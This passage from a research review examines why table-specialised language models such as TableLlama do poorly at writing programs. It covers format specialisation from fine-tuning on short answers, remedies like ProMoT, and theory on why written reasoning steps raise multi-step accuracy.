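| Table-LLaVA-7B | 1.30% | 0% | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 11.04% | 0% |
| TableLLM-Llama3.1-8B | 22.73% | 6.49% | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.64% | 4.55% |
| TableGPT2-7B | 67.53% | 32.47% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.70% | 15.58% |

Table-LLaVA-7B reads tables as images, and its developers built it on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The original model produced code that ran for about 17 questions, and Table-LLaVA-7B did so for about 2. The difference is too large to put down to chance, and it is the best sign in these benchmarks that a table model became less able, or less inclined, to write code. But none of the original model's 17 or so working programs drew the right chart, so the loss was only in producing code that runs.

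The other two table models wrote working code more often than their general counterparts. TableGPT2-7B also beat GPT-4o, which, when given the tables as text, wrote code that ran for 40.26% of questions and was right for 20.13%. Several people, including the benchmark's first author, worked on both TableGPT2 and the benchmark, so a result from another team would be more convincing, but TableGPT2-7B also did well in ReasonTabQA.

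TableLlama scored zero on both measures. The comparison again leaves out its starting model, but Llama2-7B-Chat had also scored zero on TableBench's chart questions. TableLlama was also weak at fact checking without code, giving the exact answer to 14.3% of questions, against 30.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. A lost ability to program can therefore explain only part of its poor results. *RealHiTBench* describes many of the table models as overfitted, meaning they had adapted too closely to their training examples.

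### The same starting model with different table data

Deng and colleagues trained Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3 on each team's data, which avoids the problem of different starting models. They represented TableLlama's data with 107,000 examples from three of its question-answering and fact-checking datasets. They did not test whether the models could write programs, but some of their tests require arithmetic.

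One is TabMWP, a set of school mathematics problems about tables that neither TableLlama's nor TableLLM-7B's data includes:

| Starting model | Before table training | After TableLlama's data | After TableLLM-7B's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 66.9% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| OLMo | 54.4% | 72.9% | 65.5% |
| Phi-3 | 76.1% | 74.8% | 81.2% |

Training on short answers does not appear to have destroyed the models' ability to calculate. The middle column is higher than the first for Mistral and OLMo, and only slightly lower for Phi-3. Training on the data with explanations gave the best result for Mistral and Phi-3, but not for OLMo.

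Results on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports, give more support to the direct-answer explanation. Training on TableLlama's data lowered Mistral's accuracy from 18.0% to 5.6% and OLMo's from 14.3% to 9.9%, although it raised Phi-3's from 13.0% to 18.3%. Training on TableLLM-7B's data raised all three, but that data includes TAT-QA questions, so the comparison is not fair.

Training on explanations can also leave a model stuck in one output format. After Mistral was trained on TableLLM-7B's data, its accuracy on TabFact fell from 62.3% to 11.9%. TabFact has only two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The model was presumably writing something other than the single label that the scoring required. TableLLM-7B may also have answered in the wrong format when Pan and colleagues asked it for Python.

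The published version of *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 16 table benchmarks that the choice of starting model matters more than the training data. This supports the view that TableLlama and TableLLM-7B did badly on ReasonTabQA largely because they were built on old models.

In *Rethinking Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng and Mihalcea (2025) compared existing table models with the models they were trained from and found significant declines, both in general abilities and on table tasks outside their training. This seems to conflict with *TableLlama*, which reports that its model beat its starting model by 5 to 44 points on six datasets outside its training tasks. The choice of tasks could explain the disagreement, since a model that has learned to give short answers to table questions will do well on new datasets that also call for short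 answers.

The declines may also have come more from training settings than from the form of the answers. Deng and Mihalcea found that the learning rate made a large difference. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into a table model called TAMA, using carefully chosen settings and 2,600 examples, and they report that it kept the original model's general abilities. TableLlama's developers had used several hundred times as many examples.

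Newer table models look better in general. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that TAMA, TableGPT2 and the Table-R1 family did notably well on tables with nested headers, such as those in HiTab. These results measure accuracy rather than the ability to write programs, but they are a reason not to generalise from TableLlama to all table models.

### What retraining recovered

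Retraining can also test whether the ability is lost or merely unused, because an unused ability should come back quickly. Pan and colleagues first fine-tuned TableLlama on worked solutions that contained code. They then applied TabCodeRL, their version of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

TabCodeRL's main reward is 0 if the software cannot extract any code from the response, 0.5 if the code fails to run, 1 if it runs but gives the wrong answer, and 3 if the answer is right. The model can get up to 0.5 more for reading the right tables and up to 1 more for code that resembles a correct program written for the same question. A correct answer without code gets nothing, so the reward discourages the habit of answering without programs.

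| Model | Before | After both stages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableLlama-7B | 13.23% | 20.43% | 7.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.86% | 34.46% | 22.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning trace | 40.97% | 58.01% | 17.04 |

TableLlama and the DeepSeek model started from almost the same score, but the DeepSeek model gained three times as much. It was probably more capable from the start, since with the same Python prompt it had already scored 47.8% on HiTab and 47.4% on WikiTableQuestions, about twice TableLlama's scores. Its ReasonTabQA score was 21.94% after fine-tuning on worked solutions alone, and 33.42% after TabCodeRL without that first stage. Pan and colleagues don't report the stages separately for TableLlama.

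Even after retraining on questions from the same benchmark, TableLlama remained well below the 33.24% that Llama-3.1-8B reached with no retraining. This counts against the idea that TableLlama had a strong but unused ability to write programs. It seems most likely that the model it was built on was weak at writing programs, because retraining can't restore an ability that was never there. But the result would be the same if training on two million table examples had permanently damaged that ability.

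The retraining method may also have suited TableLlama badly, because a model learns only from questions where some of its responses are right and others wrong. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to each question. If each has a 10% chance of being right, about 81% of questions will have at least one correct response. If the chance is 1%, only about 15% will. The model therefore learns little from questions it can almost never solve. The overall score of 13% doesn't show how many such questions there are, since it could come from a few questions that the model usually gets right or from many that it occasionally gets right.

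### How far the direct-answer explanation holds

It is plausible but unproven that TableLlama lost the ability to write programs. Its training responses were short and contained no programs, and it does far worse on HiTab when asked for Python. These facts make it likely that training limited the form of its answers. They don't show that it lost an ability to program, because related models from the Llama 2 generation were already very poor at writing programs about tables. The case is weaker for TableLLM-7B, since at least some of its training responses contained explanations, and TableGPT2-7B doesn't have the weakness. The age of the starting models explains more of the pattern in ReasonTabQA than training on direct answers does.

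A fairly simple test would settle much of this. Researchers could give the ReasonTabQA questions to the starting models, LongLoRA 7B and CodeLlama 7B Instruct, with the same prompt used for TableLlama and TableLLM-7B. They could then count how many responses from each model contain code and how many contain code that runs. Table training would be the likely cause only if the starting models wrote runnable programs much more often than the table models did.

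## How does training on short answers change the form of everything a model writes?

Some of the table models' lowest scores probably came from answers in a form that the tests could not accept. This kind of format specialisation can develop within a few hundred training steps because the training responses share a format. If every answer is a bare number, every example pushes the model towards starting with a digit and stopping soon afterwards, even though the numbers differ.

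### The push at the first token

Before a model assigns probabilities to the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token $v$ with score $z_v$ gets the probability

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the training response has token $y$ at this position, the position adds $-\log p_y$ to the loss, which equals $-z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating with respect to each score gives

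$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - t_v$$

where $t_v$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction. The target's score rises in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and every other score falls in proportion to that token's current probability, so the wrong tokens that the model currently favours fall the most.

As an invented example, suppose a model starts 90% of its responses to table questions with "To", as in "To find the total", and splits the other 10% evenly among the digits 1 to 9. We train it on nine questions whose answers start with the nine different digits. The table shows the push on each score, which is $t_v - p_v$:

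| First token | Starting probability | Push when the answer starts with 4 | Average push over all nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| "4" | 0.011 | +0.99 | +0.10 |
| Each other digit | 0.011 | −0.01 | +0.10 |

The score for "4" rises sharply on the question whose answer starts with 4 and falls slightly on the other eight. Averaged over all nine questions, every digit gets the same small upward push, so the average doesn't show which digit is right for which question. Every example lowers the score for "To" by the same amount, so those changes add up instead of cancelling.

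In a real model, the pushes toward different answers cancel only in part, because the scores depend on weights that respond to the question. Training can raise the score of "4" for one question and "7" for another, but only by adjusting weights that respond to the differences between the questions. Lowering the score of "To" doesn't depend on those differences, and an adjustment that works for every training question is also likely to affect prompts outside the training data.

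The push against "To" weakens as "To" becomes less likely. Once its probability has fallen to 10%, the push is only 0.10, and most of the remaining gradient concerns which digit to write. We therefore expect a model to learn the form of the answers before their content.

### What one token can do to accuracy

To illustrate the effect on accuracy, suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it writes steps and 20% of the time when it doesn't. These numbers are also invented. If it starts with steps 90% of the time, its accuracy is

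$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 83\%$$

If training on short answers cuts the share of responses with steps to 10%, accuracy becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 27\%$$

The model is as accurate as before both when it writes out steps and when it answers directly. Its score falls 56 points only because it writes steps less often. The same change would not lower its score on simple lookups, where a direct answer might be right as often as a worked one.

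The illustration assumes that software picks each token at random according to its probability. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The change is then abrupt, because the model writes steps on a question as long as "To" is the most likely first token and stops writing them once a digit becomes more likely.

Experiments on models with no such fine-tuning show that the first token can matter this much. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave GSM8K problems to PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, without asking for steps. With greedy decoding, the model usually answered at once and scored 34.8%. They then forced each of the ten most likely first tokens in turn and let the model continue greedily. One problem was to find the price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The greedy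 answer was "$60.00". The tenth most likely first token, "We", led to a full calculation and the right answer, $64.

Accuracy rose to 63.2% when Wang and Zhou selected among the ten responses by how confident the model was in the tokens of its final answer. Some of that gain comes from having ten responses to choose from, but sampling ten responses at random and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to only 40.6%, because the samples still tended to start with a direct answer. The model could evidently solve many problems that it got wrong by default, although reasoning steps were harder to find this way on complex artificial tasks.

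### Trivia questions answered "True"

Wang and colleagues trained an mT5 model to make True/False judgements, and after 300 steps it answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False". The training set, RTE, has only 2,490 pairs of sentences, and each step used 64 examples, so by then the model had been through the data almost eight times. After 500 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

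These failures occurred even though each test prompt included a worked example in the right form. The researchers also trained a separate copy of mT5 on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions answered with a letter from A to D. The scores below are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Test | Required answer | Before training | After True/False training | After letter training |
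|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | True, False or Neither | 46.43 | 73.21 | 0.00 |
| WiC (word meanings) | True or False | 49.69 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA | A name or short phrase | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| English to German | A sentence | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| XSum (summaries) | A sentence | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

True/False training improved the score on CB, a similar task with similar labels, while WiC stayed at about 50%, the score expected from guessing. Training on letter answers reduced both scores to zero, so the model can't have been guessing between "True" and "False" and was presumably writing letters. It had therefore specialised in a particular set of labels, not just in short answers.

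Training on long responses can also change the form of a model's other answers. Wang and colleagues trained mT5 to translate English into French, and it then wrote French when asked for German. When asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, answered "Milwaukee, Wisconsin", and went on to further questions. A test that requires an exact match would mark this response wrong, although the model still gave the correct answer.

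Training on a mixture of the two datasets did much less damage. The TriviaQA score fell to 15.76, compared with 0.15 after True/False training alone and 0.03 after French training alone. This fits the gradient explanation. When the data contains two forms, neither lowers the loss on every example, so the model has to use the prompt to choose between them. However, the summary score still fell from 6.41 to 0.44.

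Training on short labels may do more harm than training on longer text. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned versions of the small model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its original training. Those trained on classification lost an average of 61.4% of their scores on writing summaries and questions, while those trained on writing tasks changed by only 0.3% on classification. But the classification test could detect little harm, because the starting models were no better than chance and Sun and Dredze read the answers from the scores of the labels, so the models did not have to write anything. When mT5 had to write the labels itself, French training lowered its CB score from 46.43 to 16.07.

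### Separating form from content

To measure how much of the early training concerned form, Wang and colleagues made a copy of RTE with randomly shuffled labels. These labels are unrelated to the sentences, so the only useful thing a model can learn from the copy is to answer "True" or "False". For the same batch of sentences, the researchers computed one gradient with the real labels and another with the shuffled labels, then compared their directions using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

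The similarity was close to 1 at the start of training, so the real labels were changing the weights in almost the same direction as the shuffled ones. After 400 steps, when almost every response was "True" or "False", it had fallen to about 0.2. Shuffling two equally common labels leaves about half of them unchanged. This overlap would give a similarity of around 0.5 if the gradients were otherwise unrelated, so it doesn't explain a value near 1. The measure also ignores the size of the gradients, so it doesn't show what share of the change in the weights came from learning form.

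Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OraclePhys*, went further and trained a model entirely on shuffled answers. They gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of steel-framed buildings and asked it to rank the storeys by how much each would deform under a sideways load. After training on correct rankings, it identified the storey that would deform most in 86% of new, taller buildings. Its accuracy was 25% before any training and 24% after training on shuffled rankings in the same format, so learning the format alone did not improve its predictions.

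The model trained on correct rankings also kept using the answer format it had learned when the researchers gave it an equivalent problem in a new subject, heat flow, but its answers were right no more often than chance.

Another copy of Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned only to say whether a building passed or failed a safety limit. When asked to rank the storeys, it picked the worst one 15% of the time, less often than the model without fine-tuning. With two worked rankings in the prompt, it scored 32%, compared with 30% for the model without fine-tuning. The low score therefore came from the form of its answers, which two examples could correct. One example had not been enough for mT5, but mT5 is a much older model and Li and colleagues used LoRA, so the number of examples may not explain the difference.

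The shuffling method can also sort individual tokens. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to data that teaches models to use software tools. They briefly trained a model on shuffled pairs of requests and responses, then checked which tokens in the original data had become easier to predict. These were the parts that many responses share, such as the label "Action:" and the stock phrase "Based on the user's request". The other tokens contained reasoning about the particular request. When they gave the reasoning tokens more weight in training, Llama 3 8B's average score on four tests of tool use rose from 52.5 to 59.3.

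Some tokens in a worked solution are mostly form and others are mostly content, but the single token of a True/False answer has to be both. Training on shuffled labels would make "True" easier to predict even for sentences where it is wrong, so this method would classify the whole answer as boilerplate.

Newer models also learn form first. In the card game that Jin and colleagues used, the format loss of a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters settled by checkpoint 50, but its accuracy under the changed card values kept improving until about checkpoint 140. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains this order with a toy model. The form of the answers is the same in every example, so it takes little information to specify, while the content varies and needs more data. The toy model is meant as a conceptual illustration, not a measurement of a real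 model.

### Putting the form into a removable prompt

Wang and colleagues used the order of learning to design a remedy called ProMoT (Prompt Tuning with Model Tuning). In the first stage, they freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors placed before the vectors that represent the input's words. The soft prompt's vectors don't correspond to words themselves, but training adjusts them until the model answers "True" or "False".

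In the second stage, they freeze the soft prompt, leave it attached, and train the model itself. The soft prompt has already made "True" and "False" the likely first tokens, leaving little probability for any others. Training pushes down each of those other tokens in proportion to its probability, so it now pushes them down only slightly, and the model's weights change mainly to improve the content of the answers. For a task that needs another form of answer, the user removes the soft prompt.

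ProMoT kept the TriviaQA score at 17.64, compared with 17.58 for the original mT5 and 0.15 after ordinary fine-tuning. The summary score rose slightly, from 6.41 to 7.02. On RTE itself, ProMoT's accuracy was 92.78%, compared with 92.06% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of two questions out of 277.

The results after French training suggest that specialising in one form of output can also hide a gain in skill. Ordinary fine-tuning on French lowered the English-to-German score from 3.97 to 0.67, but with ProMoT the score rose to 15.52. The model had apparently learned something about translation in general but could not use it while it wrote everything in French. ProMoT did not protect every task, and the summary score fell to 1.49.

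The soft prompt has to be trained before the model. When Wang and colleagues trained the two together on RTE, the TriviaQA score fell to 0.75. A fixed random prompt gave 0.83, and a worked example in ordinary words gave 0.03. Using LoRA instead of a soft prompt in the first stage was also less effective. After French training, the TriviaQA score was about 5 with LoRA and 13.63 with a soft prompt.

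A soft prompt without ProMoT's second stage is a strong alternative. It reached 91.34% accuracy on RTE, answering only four fewer questions correctly than ProMoT, and it cannot cause forgetting because the model's own weights never change. The second stage helped more on OpenbookQA, where it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 81.6%.

All of these tests used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the soft prompt may not absorb all of the form. On PaLM 8B, which is closer in design to current language models than mT5 is, French training with ProMoT still lowered the average score on eight other tasks from 26.09 to 22.37, compared with 17.80 after ordinary fine-tuning.

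### Changing the labels around the question

If a model learns to link a form of response with a kind of prompt, changing how the training prompts look should protect its behaviour on other prompts. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*. They use "format" to mean the labels around the text, which were either "Question:" and "Answer:" or "Problem:" and "Result:".

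The researchers first trained each model to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, using one of two pairs of labels. They then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, whose responses are worked solutions, with either the same labels or the other pair. Finally, they gave it MMLU questions with the original labels and counted how often it still answered in the required form. Before the GSM8K training, every model did so at least 99.98% of the time.

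| Model | Labels for MMLU | After GSM8K with the same labels | After GSM8K with the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Question/Answer | 97.35% | 100.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Question/Answer | 44.77% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-4B | Question/Answer | 68.64% | 99.99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Problem/Result | 85.98% | 99.01% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Problem/Result | 82.35% | 99.34% |
| Qwen3-4B | Problem/Result | 88.35% | 96.08% |

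Sharing the labels caused more interference in all six comparisons. Using different labels moved the interference to the other pair of labels rather than removing it. After Qwen3-4B had learned MMLU with "Question:" and GSM8K with "Problem:", it still followed the MMLU instructions 99.99% of the time when the prompt used "Question:", but with "Problem:" the rate fell from 99.97% to 13.30%. Its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems still rose from 22% to about 67%.

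In this experiment, the models start out answering with letters and drift towards worked solutions, which is the opposite direction from fine-tuning on direct answers. The same formula for the gradient applies in both directions, but the experiment doesn't show that short answers would displace worked solutions as easily.

Ren and colleagues also measured the first token directly. They fine-tuned versions of the three models that already followed instructions on 50,000 worked mathematics solutions, then gave them MMLU questions with an instruction to return only a letter:

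| Model | Probability that the first token is A, B, C or D | Responses not in the required form | Accuracy, with the letter taken from anywhere in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.954 → 0.201 | 20.5% → 99.9% | 54.5% → 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.962 → 0.371 | 59.9% → 88.1% | 55.4% → 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.981 → 0.399 | 11.4% → 63.7% | 69.4% → 68.1% |

The change at the first token resembles the invented 90% to 10% example, but accuracy fell much less. One likely reason is that these models moved towards writing more steps, which seldom makes an answer worse. Training on direct answers makes a model write fewer steps, so its accuracy could fall far more on problems that need them.

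Using different labels protected these instruction-following models less reliably. When the mathematics data used "Problem:" and "Result:", Qwen3-4B broke the required form in 31.5% of its responses to "Question:" prompts, compared with 63.7% when the labels matched. Qwen2.5-1.5B broke it in 99.5% of responses, almost the same as the 99.9% with matching labels.

Ren and colleagues attribute the drift to many small pushes that add up. They measured the size of each push as the squared length of $p - t$, which can't exceed 2. Leaving out every token with a value above 1.8 did not help Qwen3-4B, which then broke the required form in 65.4% of responses. Short answers may instead change a model's form through fewer, larger pushes if the model strongly prefers to write steps. In the earlier example, where "To" has a probability of 90%, the first push has a value of about 1.79. If the probability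 were 95%, the value would be about 1.89, above the cut-off.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can still write programs. If the gradient argument is right, a model trained on bare numbers will start its answers with code less often, and it will do worse when it has to begin a program itself than when the prompt supplies the first lines. HumanEval prompts supply a function's opening line and description, so a model could keep its HumanEval score and still answer a table question with only a number.

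## Why does multi-step accuracy fall when the steps are no longer written?

Training on short answers makes a model less likely to begin with a calculation. This lowers its accuracy only if writing the calculation helped, which the invented example with 90% and 20% assumed. Real models show a similar gap on some tasks, as PaLM-2 Large did on GSM8K when Wang and Zhou steered it away from answering at once. The gap comes largely from how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, computes each token.

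### How much one pass can do

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer combines the results of the layer below, for the current token and all earlier ones, and passes new results to the layer above. The top layer produces the probabilities for the next token, so a model with 32 layers goes through 32 rounds of computation before it produces each token. Many computations can run in parallel within a round, but none can use the result of another in the same round.

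Each token the model writes starts another pass. The new token enters at the first layer, and every layer can combine it with the results stored for earlier tokens, so a response of 100 tokens allows a chain of up to 3,200 rounds. In the airline question, a model that answers "4,214" must choose the "4" after a single pass, so by then it must have done two divisions and a subtraction, at least roughly. Writing out the steps lets the model spread that work over many passes.

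Some problems depend on this chain more than others. Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, lists a series of swaps ("swap the first and third", "swap the second and fifth") and asks where each cup ends up. If the model writes down the new row after every swap, each step needs only the last row and the next swap. If it writes nothing down, it has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps inside its layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 4 rounds for 16 swaps and 10 for 1,024. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

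By contrast, finding out whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones doesn't require going through the items in any particular order. A layer can process the whole list at once, so a longer list doesn't need a longer chain of steps.

### What theorists have proved

Theorists describe the limits of a single pass with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to this class if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using gates for AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. The circuits may get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper. Earlier proofs had placed transformers that answer at once inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the model may write some tokens before it answers an input of length $n$:

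| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

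The second row applies to short answers, because the base-2 logarithm of a 1,000-token input length is about 10, roughly the number of tokens in a short answer. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help. These results concern growth rates, though, so they don't give an exact length at which a response becomes long enough.

For longer chains, the proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one move of the machine. To find out what is on the tape now, the transformer looks back over the recorded moves. One token per move is enough, which gives the left-hand side of

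$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ moves, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set that a transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The right-hand side is an upper bound on what the written tokens can add, since an ordinary computer could do the same work in roughly the square of the time.

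The left-hand side assumes an idealised transformer. Its attention must average evenly over the positions it selects, a position must not attend to itself, and each layer must be able to rescale a chosen part of its input instead of all of it. The upper bounds hold without these assumptions. For both the left-hand side and the upper bounds, the precision of the model's numbers can grow slowly with the length of the text.

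*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that each number is stored in a constant number of bits, as in real hardware. Under this assumption, a transformer that answers immediately is even weaker and cannot take a majority vote over inputs of unlimited length. If it can write $T$ tokens first, it can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve, provided the size of its token vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length.

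Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four artificial tasks. One was adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division, which a transformer can do in parallel. A single layer was enough for the simplest version, deciding whether the sum is odd or even. The other three tasks were shuffles like the cup problem, repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit gate by gate. On these, models that didn't write out steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while models that did succeeded unless they had only a few layers.

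Later theory has not changed this conclusion. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while transformers with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine.

These theorems have important caveats. The claim that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰ is widely believed but unproven. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. And the limits apply as inputs grow without bound, so they don't rule out a 32-layer model doing two divisions and a subtraction in one pass. The theory gives good reason to expect trouble with long chains of dependent steps, but experiments are needed to measure how much trouble a real model has with school mathematics or a company's accounts.

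Fine-tuning on direct answers doesn't change the number of layers in the network, so a model that stops writing steps has fewer rounds of computation for the same problem, even if the training has damaged nothing inside it.

### Handing the arithmetic to an interpreter

With a program of thoughts, the model writes code and an interpreter does the serial work. PAL was an early version of this method, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Synthesis by Design*. To keep a running total of a 1,000-row column in a chain of thought, the model would have to write thousands of tokens and could make a mistake at any row. A program needs about one line, and the interpreter does the additions. The model still has to pick the right column and operation, but the length of its response no longer depends on the number of rows.

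*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how many errors are pure arithmetic. The researchers fine-tuned T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, then scored its responses before and after correcting the arithmetic with a calculator. If the model had written "5 + 5 = 11. 11 * 2 = 22", the calculator changed the 11 to 10 in both places and the result to 20. Accuracy rose from 21.99% to 38.21%, so the model had set up many problems correctly and then miscalculated. PaLM 540B, a far larger model, gained less than two percentage points from the same corrections because it made fewer arithmetic errors.

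The calculator can only correct steps that the model writes out, so it can't help when the model answers with just "22". A model that switches to direct answers therefore loses both its extra passes and any benefit from tools that check or carry out its calculations.

A model trained only on answers should therefore be weak at solving multi-step problems, including those in its own training task. The claim that this training also harms reasoning on other tasks needs separate evidence, because the model used to write steps on those tasks and might still do so.

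### What a model learns from answers alone

Magister and colleagues compared T5 XXL trained on bare GSM8K answers with the same model trained on worked solutions:

| Training responses | Examples | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6,725 | 8.11% |
| The dataset's own worked solutions | 6,725 | 19.94% |
| Solutions written by PaLM 540B | 5,337 | 21.99% |
| Solutions written by PaLM 540B, one fifth of the data | 1,067 | 11.22% |

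According to one caption in the paper, the 8.11% model was not fine-tuned. But according to the text, the researchers trained it on the original answers, and another table lists 6,725 examples for it. If the text is right, T5 learned more from about a thousand worked solutions than from 6,725 answers.

Extra passes are probably not the whole reason. In another task, tracking a coin through a series of flips, the researchers trained T5 on examples with two flips and tested it on three. The model trained on bare answers was right 13.10% of the time, and the one trained on written steps 86.70%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the first model must have learned some rule that worked for two flips but usually gave the wrong answer for three. The task only requires knowing whether the number of flips is odd or even, and Li and colleagues found that one layer is enough for that. T5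 had enough layers, but the bare answers were not enough to identify the right rule, which the written steps spelled out.

Training on steps did not reliably help the model generalize beyond its training examples, either. With four flips, the model trained only on answers scored 73.80% and the one trained on steps scored 70.50%. When the task was to join the last letters of words, both models scored zero on anything longer than their training examples.

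T5 is an old model, but researchers had the same difficulty with newer ones. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) wanted to fine-tune models on answers alone throughout the study. They struggled to get any improvement on GSM8K this way, so they included the worked solutions for that dataset.

Small models now have a skill in multi-step reasoning before fine-tuning that T5 never had in 2022, so training on bare answers can erode far more. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-1.7B, which has less than a sixth of T5 XXL's parameters. It scored 79.9% on GSM8K before they fine-tuned it, with its marked-off reasoning trace switched off.

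### Does the damage spread to other tasks?

Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MedQA (questions from US medical licensing exams), CosmosQA (multiple-choice questions that call for common sense) and GSM8K. Only the GSM8K training responses contained reasoning. The researchers then told each model to write numbered steps before its final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell in all three models. Across the tests as a whole, the falls were larger in Llama than in GPT-4. The researchers attributed this to larger models needing smaller changes to their weights.

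The prompt demanded steps, so a change in the default form of the answers can't easily explain these results. In the printed examples, the fine-tuned models still wrote steps, but the reasoning in them was poor. In one problem, a trader buys wheat at $20 a bag, pays $2 a bag for transport, sells at $30 and makes a total profit of $400. The original Llama worked out a profit of $8 a bag and answered 50 bags. A fine-tuned copy left out the transport, arrived at 40 bags, then divided a cost by a price to get 29.33, and kept repeating "He must have sold 29 bags" without ever giving a final answer. Another copy, trained on CosmosQA, answered a medical question with ten steps that were almost all the same sentence. Two examples don't show how common this was, although the researchers report poor reasoning on a significant number of questions.

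The written steps also seemed to have less influence on the answer. Lobo and colleagues cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and asked for a final answer. If the answer was the same as with the full reasoning, the missing steps had made no difference. After training on CosmosQA or MedQA, Llama generally gave the same answer more often than before, while GPT-4 changed little. A model that has learned to answer medical questions directly may choose an option early and then write steps that don't affect the choice.

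The study can't show that the missing steps in the training data caused the fall in accuracy. The learning rate for MedQA was 20 times the one for GSM8K, and CosmosQA supplied more than three times as many examples as GSM8K. Either difference could account for greater damage. Training Llama on the same medical questions with reasoning included would have been a cleaner test.

Kleiman and colleagues report what looks like the most extreme loss. They trained three models on worked mathematics solutions and then on three legal datasets, in which the task is to choose the right statement of a court's ruling, to spot unfair clauses in terms of service, or to say whether a sentence overrules an earlier decision. The responses are short. From the token counts for a related experiment, the legal data had only about a twelfth as many response tokens as the mathematics data for the same amount of input.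 These are the scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Before training | After mathematics | After mathematics, then law | After both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0% | 38% | 0% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 42% | 0% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 60% | 0% | 59% |

The fall from 60% to zero after legal training may show only that the model stopped giving answers in the form the test accepted. All three models also scored zero before any fine-tuning. It is hard to believe that Qwen2.5-1.5B could not solve a single school problem and then solved 60% of them after one round of fine-tuning. More likely, the test accepted only answers in a form that the mathematics training had taught. If so, the zeros after legal training don't measure how much mathematics the models could still do.

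The collapse also occurred without short answers. When Kleiman and colleagues trained Pythia on programming exercises instead of law after the mathematics, its GSM8K score fell from 38% to 1%. The responses in the programming data contain code rather than one-word labels. Both the law and programming rounds lacked worked mathematics, and training on mathematics and the second subject together prevented the loss.

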